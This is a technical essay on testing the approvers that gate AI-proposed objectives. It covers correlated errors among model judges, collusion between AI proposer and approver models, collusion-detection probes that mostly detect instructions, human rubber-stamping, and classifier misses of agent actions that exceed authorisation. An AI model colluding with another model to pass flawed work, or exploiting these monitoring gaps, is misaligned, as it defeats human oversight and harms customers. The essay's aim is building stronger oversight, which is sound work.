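If two approvers each miss 10% of bad objectives and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They miss more together if their mistakes tend to fall on the same objectives. When both have the same miss rate p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both approvers miss exactly the same objectives. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

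| Error correlation | Bad objectives both miss | Share of one approver's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column also applies to a proposer and its approver. A proposer that discards every draft it recognises as bad will submit only the bad drafts it misjudges. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an approver that misses 10% of bad objectives in general will miss 55% of the bad ones that reach it. A company that tested the approver on bad drafts from elsewhere would measure the 10% miss rate and expect much better protection than it gets.

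For approvers with different miss rates, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Replacing an approver with a less similar one lowers ρ, but the total can still rise if the new approver makes more mistakes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, regardless of who built them.

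Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

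It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Judges also gave higher marks to models more like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others, and the pattern held for every judge, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An approver that resembles the proposer may therefore overrate the proposer's drafts as well as miss their flaws.

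Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers. The three leading models are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the group of six adds three Gemini models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
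|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Difficult questions do not seem to explain this, since the correlation among leading models barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. They also tested whether the further training developers use to match models to preferences makes errors more alike. It did not in small models, and the cause of the shared errors remains unknown.

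The fourth column comes from a formula for n judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel's effective number of independent judges measures how much independent information its votes contain, not how often its majority is right. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority vote was the most accurate because each model was rarely wrong.

Errors by leading and small models were weakly correlated (0.07), but using a small model to approve a leading model's drafts would reduce shared errors only slightly. On these averages, a leading and a small model would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with about 5.5% for two leading models. The small model is also wrong a third of the time, so it would probably block many good drafts.

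Choosing a model from a different family does not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the company would learn more by measuring the pair it plans to use than by checking who made each model.

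### What a panel of judges adds

The company could appoint several judges and let them vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Kohli simulated judges who made the same kinds of mistakes individually but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The panel's nine judges were all wrong on 51 pairs, while independent voting would have produced fewer than one such pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

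With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent ones. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that above 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.6. Established methods of combining votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent voting. On the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

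Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that models share but most people reject. An approver that shared these readings would still predict customers' reactions poorly.

Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same model. On one set of comparisons, a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

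Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and write no explanation. In cases where one decision model was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language-model judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

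Part of this overlap may come from rating conventions that nobody explained to the judges. Even so, the overlap left little to gain from combining the two kinds of judge. When a decision model passed its uncertain cases to a language-model judge, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than that of the best single judge. The decision models may still be worth using because they are cheap and fast.

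None of these judges was approving objectives, and the correlation for that task could be higher or lower. But the studies found substantial overlap across very different tasks, so a company should assume that two language models share errors until its own measurements show otherwise.

### Rules that a language model wrote

A selector that isn't trained cannot pick up errors from the proposer's training data. Its errors come from its author, so how many it shares with the proposer depends on who wrote it.

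Rules written by a person can still have the same gaps as the proposer's drafts. Kohli's comparison gives some reason to expect less overlap, because people's mistakes were less alike than models' mistakes, but it did not measure how often people and models make the same mistakes.

If a language model wrote the rules, they may share the proposer's errors, just as a model's verdicts can. A model that drafts the ten-day promise without detecting the problem is unlikely to write a rule that checks for it. Suppose the proposer and the model that writes the rules each miss 10% of loopholes, with a correlation of 0.9 between their misses. They will both miss the same 9.1% of loopholes, so the rules will catch less than a tenth of those the proposer misses.

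Nobody seems to have measured how large this correlation is. The closest evidence comes from LEARN-Opt, where replacing the language models' measures with human-written ones helped on some tasks but not others.

The company can still inspect and repair such rules, unlike a language-model judge. It could ask someone who has handled complaints to list the harms, then have a model turn the list into code. It should not rely on a model similar to the one that wrote the code to review it, because the judges in Goel and colleagues' study gave higher scores to models like themselves.

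### Measuring the overlap

The direct way to measure shared errors is to give both components the same set of objectives that the company knows to be bad. Suppose each passes 10 out of 100, and 6 of those are the same. Independent mistakes would give an overlap of about 1, so

ρ = (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.56.

This estimate is rough because it comes from only 100 drafts. The true overlap could plausibly be as low as 2%, which would mean a correlation of about 0.1. The company should also read the six drafts, because they may share a flaw that a new fixed check could catch.

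Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two judges that each accept both must share an error.

The support company could use the claims "fewer customers will return under this draft than under the current objective" and "at least as many customers will return under this draft as under the current objective". It should put the two claims to each judge separately.

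This method gives only a minimum for the number of errors two judges share. Suppose both judges accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The company can detect those 6. In the other 4, both judges reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. The better the judges are at avoiding contradictions, the fewer shared errors this method finds, so a result of zero does not mean that the judges are independent.

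### Paying a supervisor to report

These measurements don't help if an approver sees a flaw and approves the draft anyway. Economists have studied that problem in firms since the 1980s. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce how much information supervisors look for and report. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the work helped inspire the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulator takes the side of the firm it regulates.

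The model has a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In a simple version, it works like this:

1. The agent learns whether the job is easy or hard. The principal does not, so an agent with an easy job can claim it was hard and keep the extra pay.
2. The supervisor investigates and finds either proof that the job was easy or nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it.
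3. The agent may offer the supervisor a secret payment to hide the proof.
4. The principal expects this, and so promises the supervisor a reward for proof before the work starts.

Suppose the agent keeps an extra 100 if the proof stays hidden, and so would pay up to 100 for silence. Secret payments are awkward to make and to spend, so say that each 1 the agent pays is worth only 0.8 to the supervisor. The principal must then offer a reward of at least

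0.8 × 100 = 80.

When the supervisor finds proof, the principal saves 100 and pays 80, for a net gain of 20. If the supervisor finds proof on half of all easy jobs, supervision brings in an average of 10 per easy job (0.5 × 20). An incorruptible supervisor would bring in 50 (0.5 × 100). If employing a supervisor costs 30 per easy job, the threat of collusion makes supervision a net loss, even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

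The principal can reduce the reward by making bribes harder to pay or by giving the agent less to gain from hiding information. If each unit the agent pays is worth only 0.3 to the supervisor, the reward needed falls from 80 to 30. If instead the agent's extra pay falls from 100 to 50, the reward needed falls from 80 to 40.

The reward works because the supervisor cannot forge proof. If the principal paid 80 for any accusation, the supervisor would accuse every agent. An approver rewarded for each rejection would likewise learn to reject good objectives. The company should reward the approver only for flaws that a test or program confirms, the same kind of evidence Ali's gate required.

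A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to monitor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. They find that the principal can ignore agreements not to monitor if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. In the company's system, software can run every test automatically, so the approver cannot skip any.

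### Splitting supervision

Dividing the supervisor's job can make collusion easier to prevent. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring between regulators can protect against capture, even if none of them is public-spirited.

For example, suppose there are two pieces of evidence against an agent, who keeps 100 if neither is revealed, 40 if one is, and nothing if both are. A single supervisor who holds both pieces could charge 100 for silence, and a supervisor who holds only one piece could charge 60.

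Now suppose two supervisors each look for one piece, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding one piece is worth 60 to the agent if the other supervisor has found nothing, and 40 if the other supervisor reports. To be sure the agent will accept, a supervisor can ask for at most 40.

| Evidence found | Reward needed with one supervisor | Total reward needed with two |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | 60 | 40 |
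| Both pieces | 100 | 80 |

The result depends on the supervisors making only safe offers, which the agent would accept whatever the circumstances. A supervisor who gambles could ask for 60 and report the evidence if the agent refuses. That supervisor always gets at least the reward of 40 and sometimes gets 60, so the smaller reward no longer prevents collusion.

The support company could have one approver test whether customers return and another test whether they complain, and keep each approver's results hidden from the other. Each approver would then have evidence the other lacks, unlike two language models reading the same draft. This may reduce shared errors as well as collusion.

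### What could serve as a bribe between models

Training can reward a model for the same behavior that a bribe would buy. If the approver scores higher when it passes the proposer's drafts, training strengthens its habit of passing them, even if neither model planned this. The table lists some ways this could happen.

| What the approver gains by approving | Where the gain comes from | How to remove it |
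|---|---|---|
| A higher training score | Developers train both models on the number of closed tickets | Score the approver only on flaws it found or missed |
| Less work | A rejection needs a written reason and brings a new draft to review | Require the same record for an approval, and score each draft separately |
| Favours in return | The models take turns as proposer and approver | Keep the roles fixed and clear the approver's memory between drafts |
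| Staying in use | Managers replace approvers that reject too often | Let someone outside the proposer's team decide, on the basis of confirmed mistakes |

Tirole's arithmetic applies here too. Suppose the approver earns 0.5 points whenever an objective it passed increases the number of closed tickets. It then gains from reporting a flaw only if each confirmed flaw earns it more than 0.5 points. The company could offer that many points, but it would be simpler to stop rewarding the approver for closed tickets.

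These gains matter only if they affect the approver's training or whether it is kept in use. If the approver is no longer being trained and nobody selects it by its approval rate, the gains don't influence its decisions, unless earlier training has already taught it to favour approvals.

AI agents can collude without being told to. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites reports of collusion among agents trained against an overseer, among AI trading agents, and among agents that review each other's work.

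### What collusion detectors measure

Colluding agents may write nothing suspicious, so researchers have built detectors that use probes to read the agents' internal activity. Published results looked nearly perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman found that these detectors mostly detect the instruction to collude rather than an agent's decision to do so.

In Mohsin and Rahman's main test, a group of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options. Some agents receive a secret instruction to push the worse option. In earlier tests, every agent with such an instruction colluded and every honest agent had none, so a detector could succeed by spotting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it.

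The table reports how well each method told two groups apart. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The method in the first row compares whole discussions instead of single agents.

| Method and comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A rule that only reads the votes, after the vote | 0.99 |
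| A published probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| A new probe trained with refusers as examples of honesty | 1.00 |
| The same new probe with the instruction removed from the agents' context | 0.61 |
| A probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Probes on agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and no instruction | 0.995 |

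The rule in the first row detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would still have been useful. A second published method flagged refusers almost as often as colluders (85% versus 88%). Reading the public discussion was not enough to detect collusion either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the worse option before the vote.

The last two rows are more encouraging because they suggest that a model's internal activity contains some trace of the decision itself. The last result is closest to the collusion the company should worry about, the kind learned in training. However, Mohsin and Rahman deliberately trained those agents to have a collusive goal, and the probes may have picked up some other trace of that training. A proposer and approver that learned to collude through a shared score might look different.

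The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at collusion when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 approvals involved collusion, the company would catch 45 of them and get 99 false alarms. It could use the alarms to decide which approvals a person should recheck, but not to prove that two models had colluded.

Before buying such a detector, the company should ask whether its makers tested it on agents that refused to collude, removed the instruction, scored it before the outcome was known, and compared it with reading the messages. Using the detector also requires access to the models' internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely give to customers.

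### Finding out which cause is at work

Without a reliable detector, the company can have a person rewrite bad drafts that the approver has passed, using plain wording and keeping the meaning, then resubmit them with no sign of where they came from. If the approver still passes them, a shared error is the more likely explanation. An approver that has learned to pass everything would also pass them, so the company can include a few obviously bad drafts to check for that.

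If the approver now rejects the rewritten drafts, it was being lenient towards that proposer or its style. The cause could be collusion, or only the leniency towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found. To tell them apart, the company could train a second copy of the approver without any reward for approvals and have both copies review the original drafts. If only the rewarded copy approves them, the reward is causing the leniency, and replacing the model while keeping the reward would probably bring it back.

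## Testing whether the approver stops bad objectives

Suppose the support company's approver passes 92 of the first 100 objectives it reviews. The approver may be rubber-stamping, or only eight of the drafts may have been bad and it stopped all eight. A proposer that learns what gets rejected will also submit fewer such drafts, so a strict approver can end up with a very high approval rate. To find out whether the approver stops bad objectives, the company has to know which objectives are bad.

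### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may carry out surveillance and searches for intelligence purposes. It meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. Agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied 11, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* Many critics took the 99.97% approval rate as proof that the court was failing to do its job.

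Clarke thinks the rate proves very little. Requests take time to prepare and losing one is embarrassing, so government lawyers have little reason to file requests they expect to lose. After thousands of requests, they also know what the judges accept. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps, which fits his explanation. But he admits that those courts might be rubber-stamping too.

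The court also warns the government before it rules. The government normally submits a proposed application at least a week in advance. A staff lawyer looks for weaknesses, a judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff pass that view on to the government, which can then amend the application, ask for a hearing or drop the request. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told Congress that the approval rate of over 99% covered only final applications. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, although he admitted that what counts as substantial can be a judgement call.

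The share of applications that pass unchanged still depends heavily on what is counted. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, so 97% passed unchanged. In the courts' own count, which starts from proposed applications and includes physical searches, the court granted 157 of 257 applications as proposed (61%), modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright.

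Even 61% may be too high. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a proposal as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would refuse it. But it does not count a case as modified if the government only added facts to its application at the court's request.

These changes could mean that the court reviews applications carefully or that it is too close to the government. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, observed that critics could accuse the court of working "hand in glove" with government lawyers, since its staff sometimes met them two or three times a week. Feedback can improve a weak application or teach the applicant how to get it approved. PROCTOR's retries were ambiguous in the same way.

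These figures don't show whether the approved applications deserved approval. The Justice Department's internal watchdog (DOJ OIG, 2021) audited the files behind 29 applications that the court had approved. After the watchdog's initial findings, the department reported 209 errors in those applications and considered four of them material. The court heard from only one side, so it could hardly have noticed a wrong fact. Studying approval rates would not have revealed these errors, though they don't prove that the court should have refused any of the 29 applications.

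The company should count first drafts, including those the proposer withdraws after a warning. It should also audit some approved objectives against evidence the approver never saw, such as complaints from real customers.

### Judges that recognise good work better than bad

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models recognise good work and, separately, how well they recognise bad work. They collected 366 incorrect programs by high-school students and had 14 language models write feedback on the mistakes. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

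Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback as valid, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness. It has little effect on overall accuracy because little of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Every judge missed the same 26% of invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught those.

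Jain and colleagues also used statistics to correct for agreeableness. Their method starts from the fact that a judge's approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = g × a + (1 − g) × m

Here g is the share of items that are good, a is the share of good items the judge approves, and m is the share of bad items it approves. If people have marked enough items to estimate a and m, the company can calculate g from the approval rate. With human marks for five models' feedback, the estimate of g for the sixth was off by at most 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto. Without human marks, the error was as high as 15.8 points. The correction estimates how many items are bad but can't identify which ones, so it is useful for auditing an approver but can't replace one.

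Those judges are old, but newer models can have the same weakness. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 pairs of English sentences. A benchmark labels one sentence in each pair as the acceptable one. For 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of about 20 human raters agreed with the label, so Tang and Qu treated those labels as unsupported.

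The three models each chose the better sentence in every pair, and a panel of all three took the majority choice. The panel disagreed with the label in 1.7% of pairs and caught 11% of the unsupported labels. The individual models caught 9 to 20%, while a single human rater caught 47%. Yet each model agreed with most people on about 94 to 95% of all pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did.

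When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught 38 to 52% of the unsupported labels but also raised many more false alarms. On a set of French sentences, the original method caught 38 to 46%, much closer to the 50% that one person caught. How readily a judge approves labels therefore depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model.

Judges can do much better when they have specific rules and the danger is fairly clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that decides whether a coding agent may take an action. The classifier has more than twenty written grounds for blocking and does not receive the agent's explanations. It blocked 83% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

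In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company's judge could make a similar mistake if it detected that an objective rewards hasty closures but approved it because a manager once asked for faster service.

### What the error rates do to 1,000 proposals

Suppose the proposer submits 1,000 objectives, of which 200 are bad. An agreeable judge approves 96% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones. A fixed check approves 98% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The last row of the table covers the case where both must approve, assuming their errors are independent.

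| Approver | Good objectives approved | Bad objectives approved | Total approved | Bad share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Judge | 768 | 150 | 918 | 16.3% |
| Fixed check | 784 | 80 | 864 | 9.3% |
| Both in series | 753 | 60 | 813 | 7.4% |

The judge is right in 818 cases, only 18 more than if it approved everything. It reduces the bad share from 20.0% to 16.3%.

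Adding the judge to the fixed check stops another 20 bad objectives, or fewer if the judge's and the check's errors overlap, but it also rejects about 31 more good ones. Adding it is worthwhile only if approving a bad objective does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (31 ÷ 20).

The formula from Jain and colleagues works here too. From the judge's approval rate of 91.8% and its two error rates, the company can calculate the share of good proposals:

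g = (0.918 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.80

But this estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the judge really approves 80% of bad objectives, not 75%, the same approval rate means about 262 of the 1,000 proposals are bad. So the company has to measure how often its judge approves bad objectives before it can interpret the judge's approval rate.

### People who approve nearly everything

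A human approver may also let bad objectives through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it properly, or approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Both lead to high approval rates, but approval rates are also high when most requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

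The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The fall suggests fatigue, but most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, the experiment is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate, because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous.

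Putting a person after the classifier would have added little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

People may review objectives more closely than commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An objective resembles a plan, since it is usually readable and needs approval less often than commands do. But users may reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

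Letting people write their own rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved or refused each action, and others first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid certain kinds of action.

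About 40% of the excessive actions went ahead when people decided case by case, and about 60% when they had set rules. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had personally approved 133. A rule that sends a doubtful objective to a person only postpones the decision, so the company still needs to test whether that person stops bad objectives.

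What the reviewer sees also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval requests showed commands but not their effects. The company's reviewer should see both the text of a draft and how the draft changes the treatment of simulated customers.

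*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions, but leaves testing this to later research. It also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Without such records, a company cannot find out what its reviewers missed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

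### Planting bad objectives

Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to test an approver, whether it is a fixed check, a language-model judge or a person. The company plants objectives it knows to be bad among ordinary proposals and counts how many the approver stops.

1. Someone outside the teams that run the proposer and approver collects the bad objectives. Simulated customers or past complaints should confirm that each one does harm. Some should be drafts that the proposer itself submitted, because the approver may miss more of those.
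2. The same person writes a good version of each, changing only the flaw. The ten-day promise, for example, could become an honest estimate that invites customers to write back at any time. An approver that rejects both versions has probably not recognised the flaw.
3. The company mixes both versions into the normal queue on different days, with the same format and supporting data as other drafts. Neither the approver nor the staff who run it know which drafts are part of the test. The planted drafts should be rare enough that a human reviewer doesn't start looking for them.
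4. Software holds back every planted draft after the verdict, so that none takes effect. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, and approving the dangerous command did not run it.
5. The company records each verdict, the reason for it and how many drafts the approver had already reviewed that day. If a judge rejects the ten-day promise for being too long, that should not count as recognising the trick.
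6. It reports missed bad objectives and rejected good ones separately, for each kind of flaw. An average could hide an approver that catches every ticket clock and misses every ten-day promise.

The company can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, so it should also choose approved objectives at random and examine closely how customers fared under them.

### How many to plant

Small tests give very uncertain results. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the approver's true miss rate if it misses 10% of the planted objectives in a test. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

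| Bad objectives planted | Missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3% to 30% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 17% |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real cases, but by the same method, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, because there were only 52 cases. Tang and Qu had planned to test whether their best model was worse than three human raters at finding unsupported labels. The model scored lower, but with only 19 such labels, the difference could have been due to chance.

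Even if an approver catches all n planted objectives, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. With 60 objectives, that is about 5%, because an approver that misses 5% would still catch all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046).

These calculations assume that the objectives are independent examples. Sixty rewordings of the ticket clock would reveal almost nothing about whether the approver catches other flaws. If the approver is a human reviewer, the company should also spread the test over several weeks, because 300 extra drafts in one day would cause the fatigue the company wants to measure.

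### Counting the good objectives lost

An approver that rejects everything will catch every bad objective planted in the test. The company therefore needs to include enough good objectives to measure false rejections, and it should try a sample of rejected real drafts on simulated customers.

Anthropic's classifier illustrates the trade-off between catching dangerous actions and allowing ordinary ones. A quick filter reviews each action, and a slower check reconsiders only what the filter blocks. Alone, the filter misses 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17% and lowers the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%.

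If the same rates applied to the 1,000 proposals, the filter alone would miss 13 bad objectives and block 68 good ones. With the slower check, the system would miss 34 and block 3. It would approve 65 more good objectives but also 21 more bad ones, which makes sense only if approving a bad objective does less than about three times as much harm as blocking a good one. The company might accept that tradeoff for routine changes to the support agent's tone, but it probably should not for objectives that affect refunds or account security.

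An approver may also reject good objectives because they are unfamiliar to language models. Tang and Qu found that the sentence pairs a model rejected even though people supported their labels were 18.9 percentage points harder for other language models than the pairs it accepted. The company should therefore read some of the rejected drafts as well as count them.

### When to test again

A new version of the approver needs a new test, even if the change was meant to improve it. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

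The company should similarly give both versions of its approver the same planted objectives, including some that nobody used to improve it.

Changing the proposer can matter too, because a new model may write objectives with different flaws. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) provides some evidence that a fixed rule can still work after such changes. Alzahrani tested a rule that replaces one arrangement of AI agents with another only if the new one does sufficiently better in a simulation. The rule wrongly approved a replacement in 3.4% of update rounds, against a target of 5%, and in 4.8% of rounds in a stricter rerun. With different proposers, the rate stayed between 3.2% and 3.5%, although better proposers produced better results.

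That stability may not carry over to a judge that reads drafts. Alzahrani's rule measured results, and the proposers submitted candidates before seeing the deciding results. The rule also left out some measures of large losses, so a replacement could pass and still be worse overall. A company that changes its proposer should at least repeat a smaller test, using bad drafts from the new model.

Tests of the approver should also use the same denominator. Alzahrani's 3.4% counts wrong approvals as a share of all update rounds, including those in which the rule approved nothing. If the rule approved a replacement in one round out of five, 17% of its approvals would be wrong (3.4 ÷ 20).
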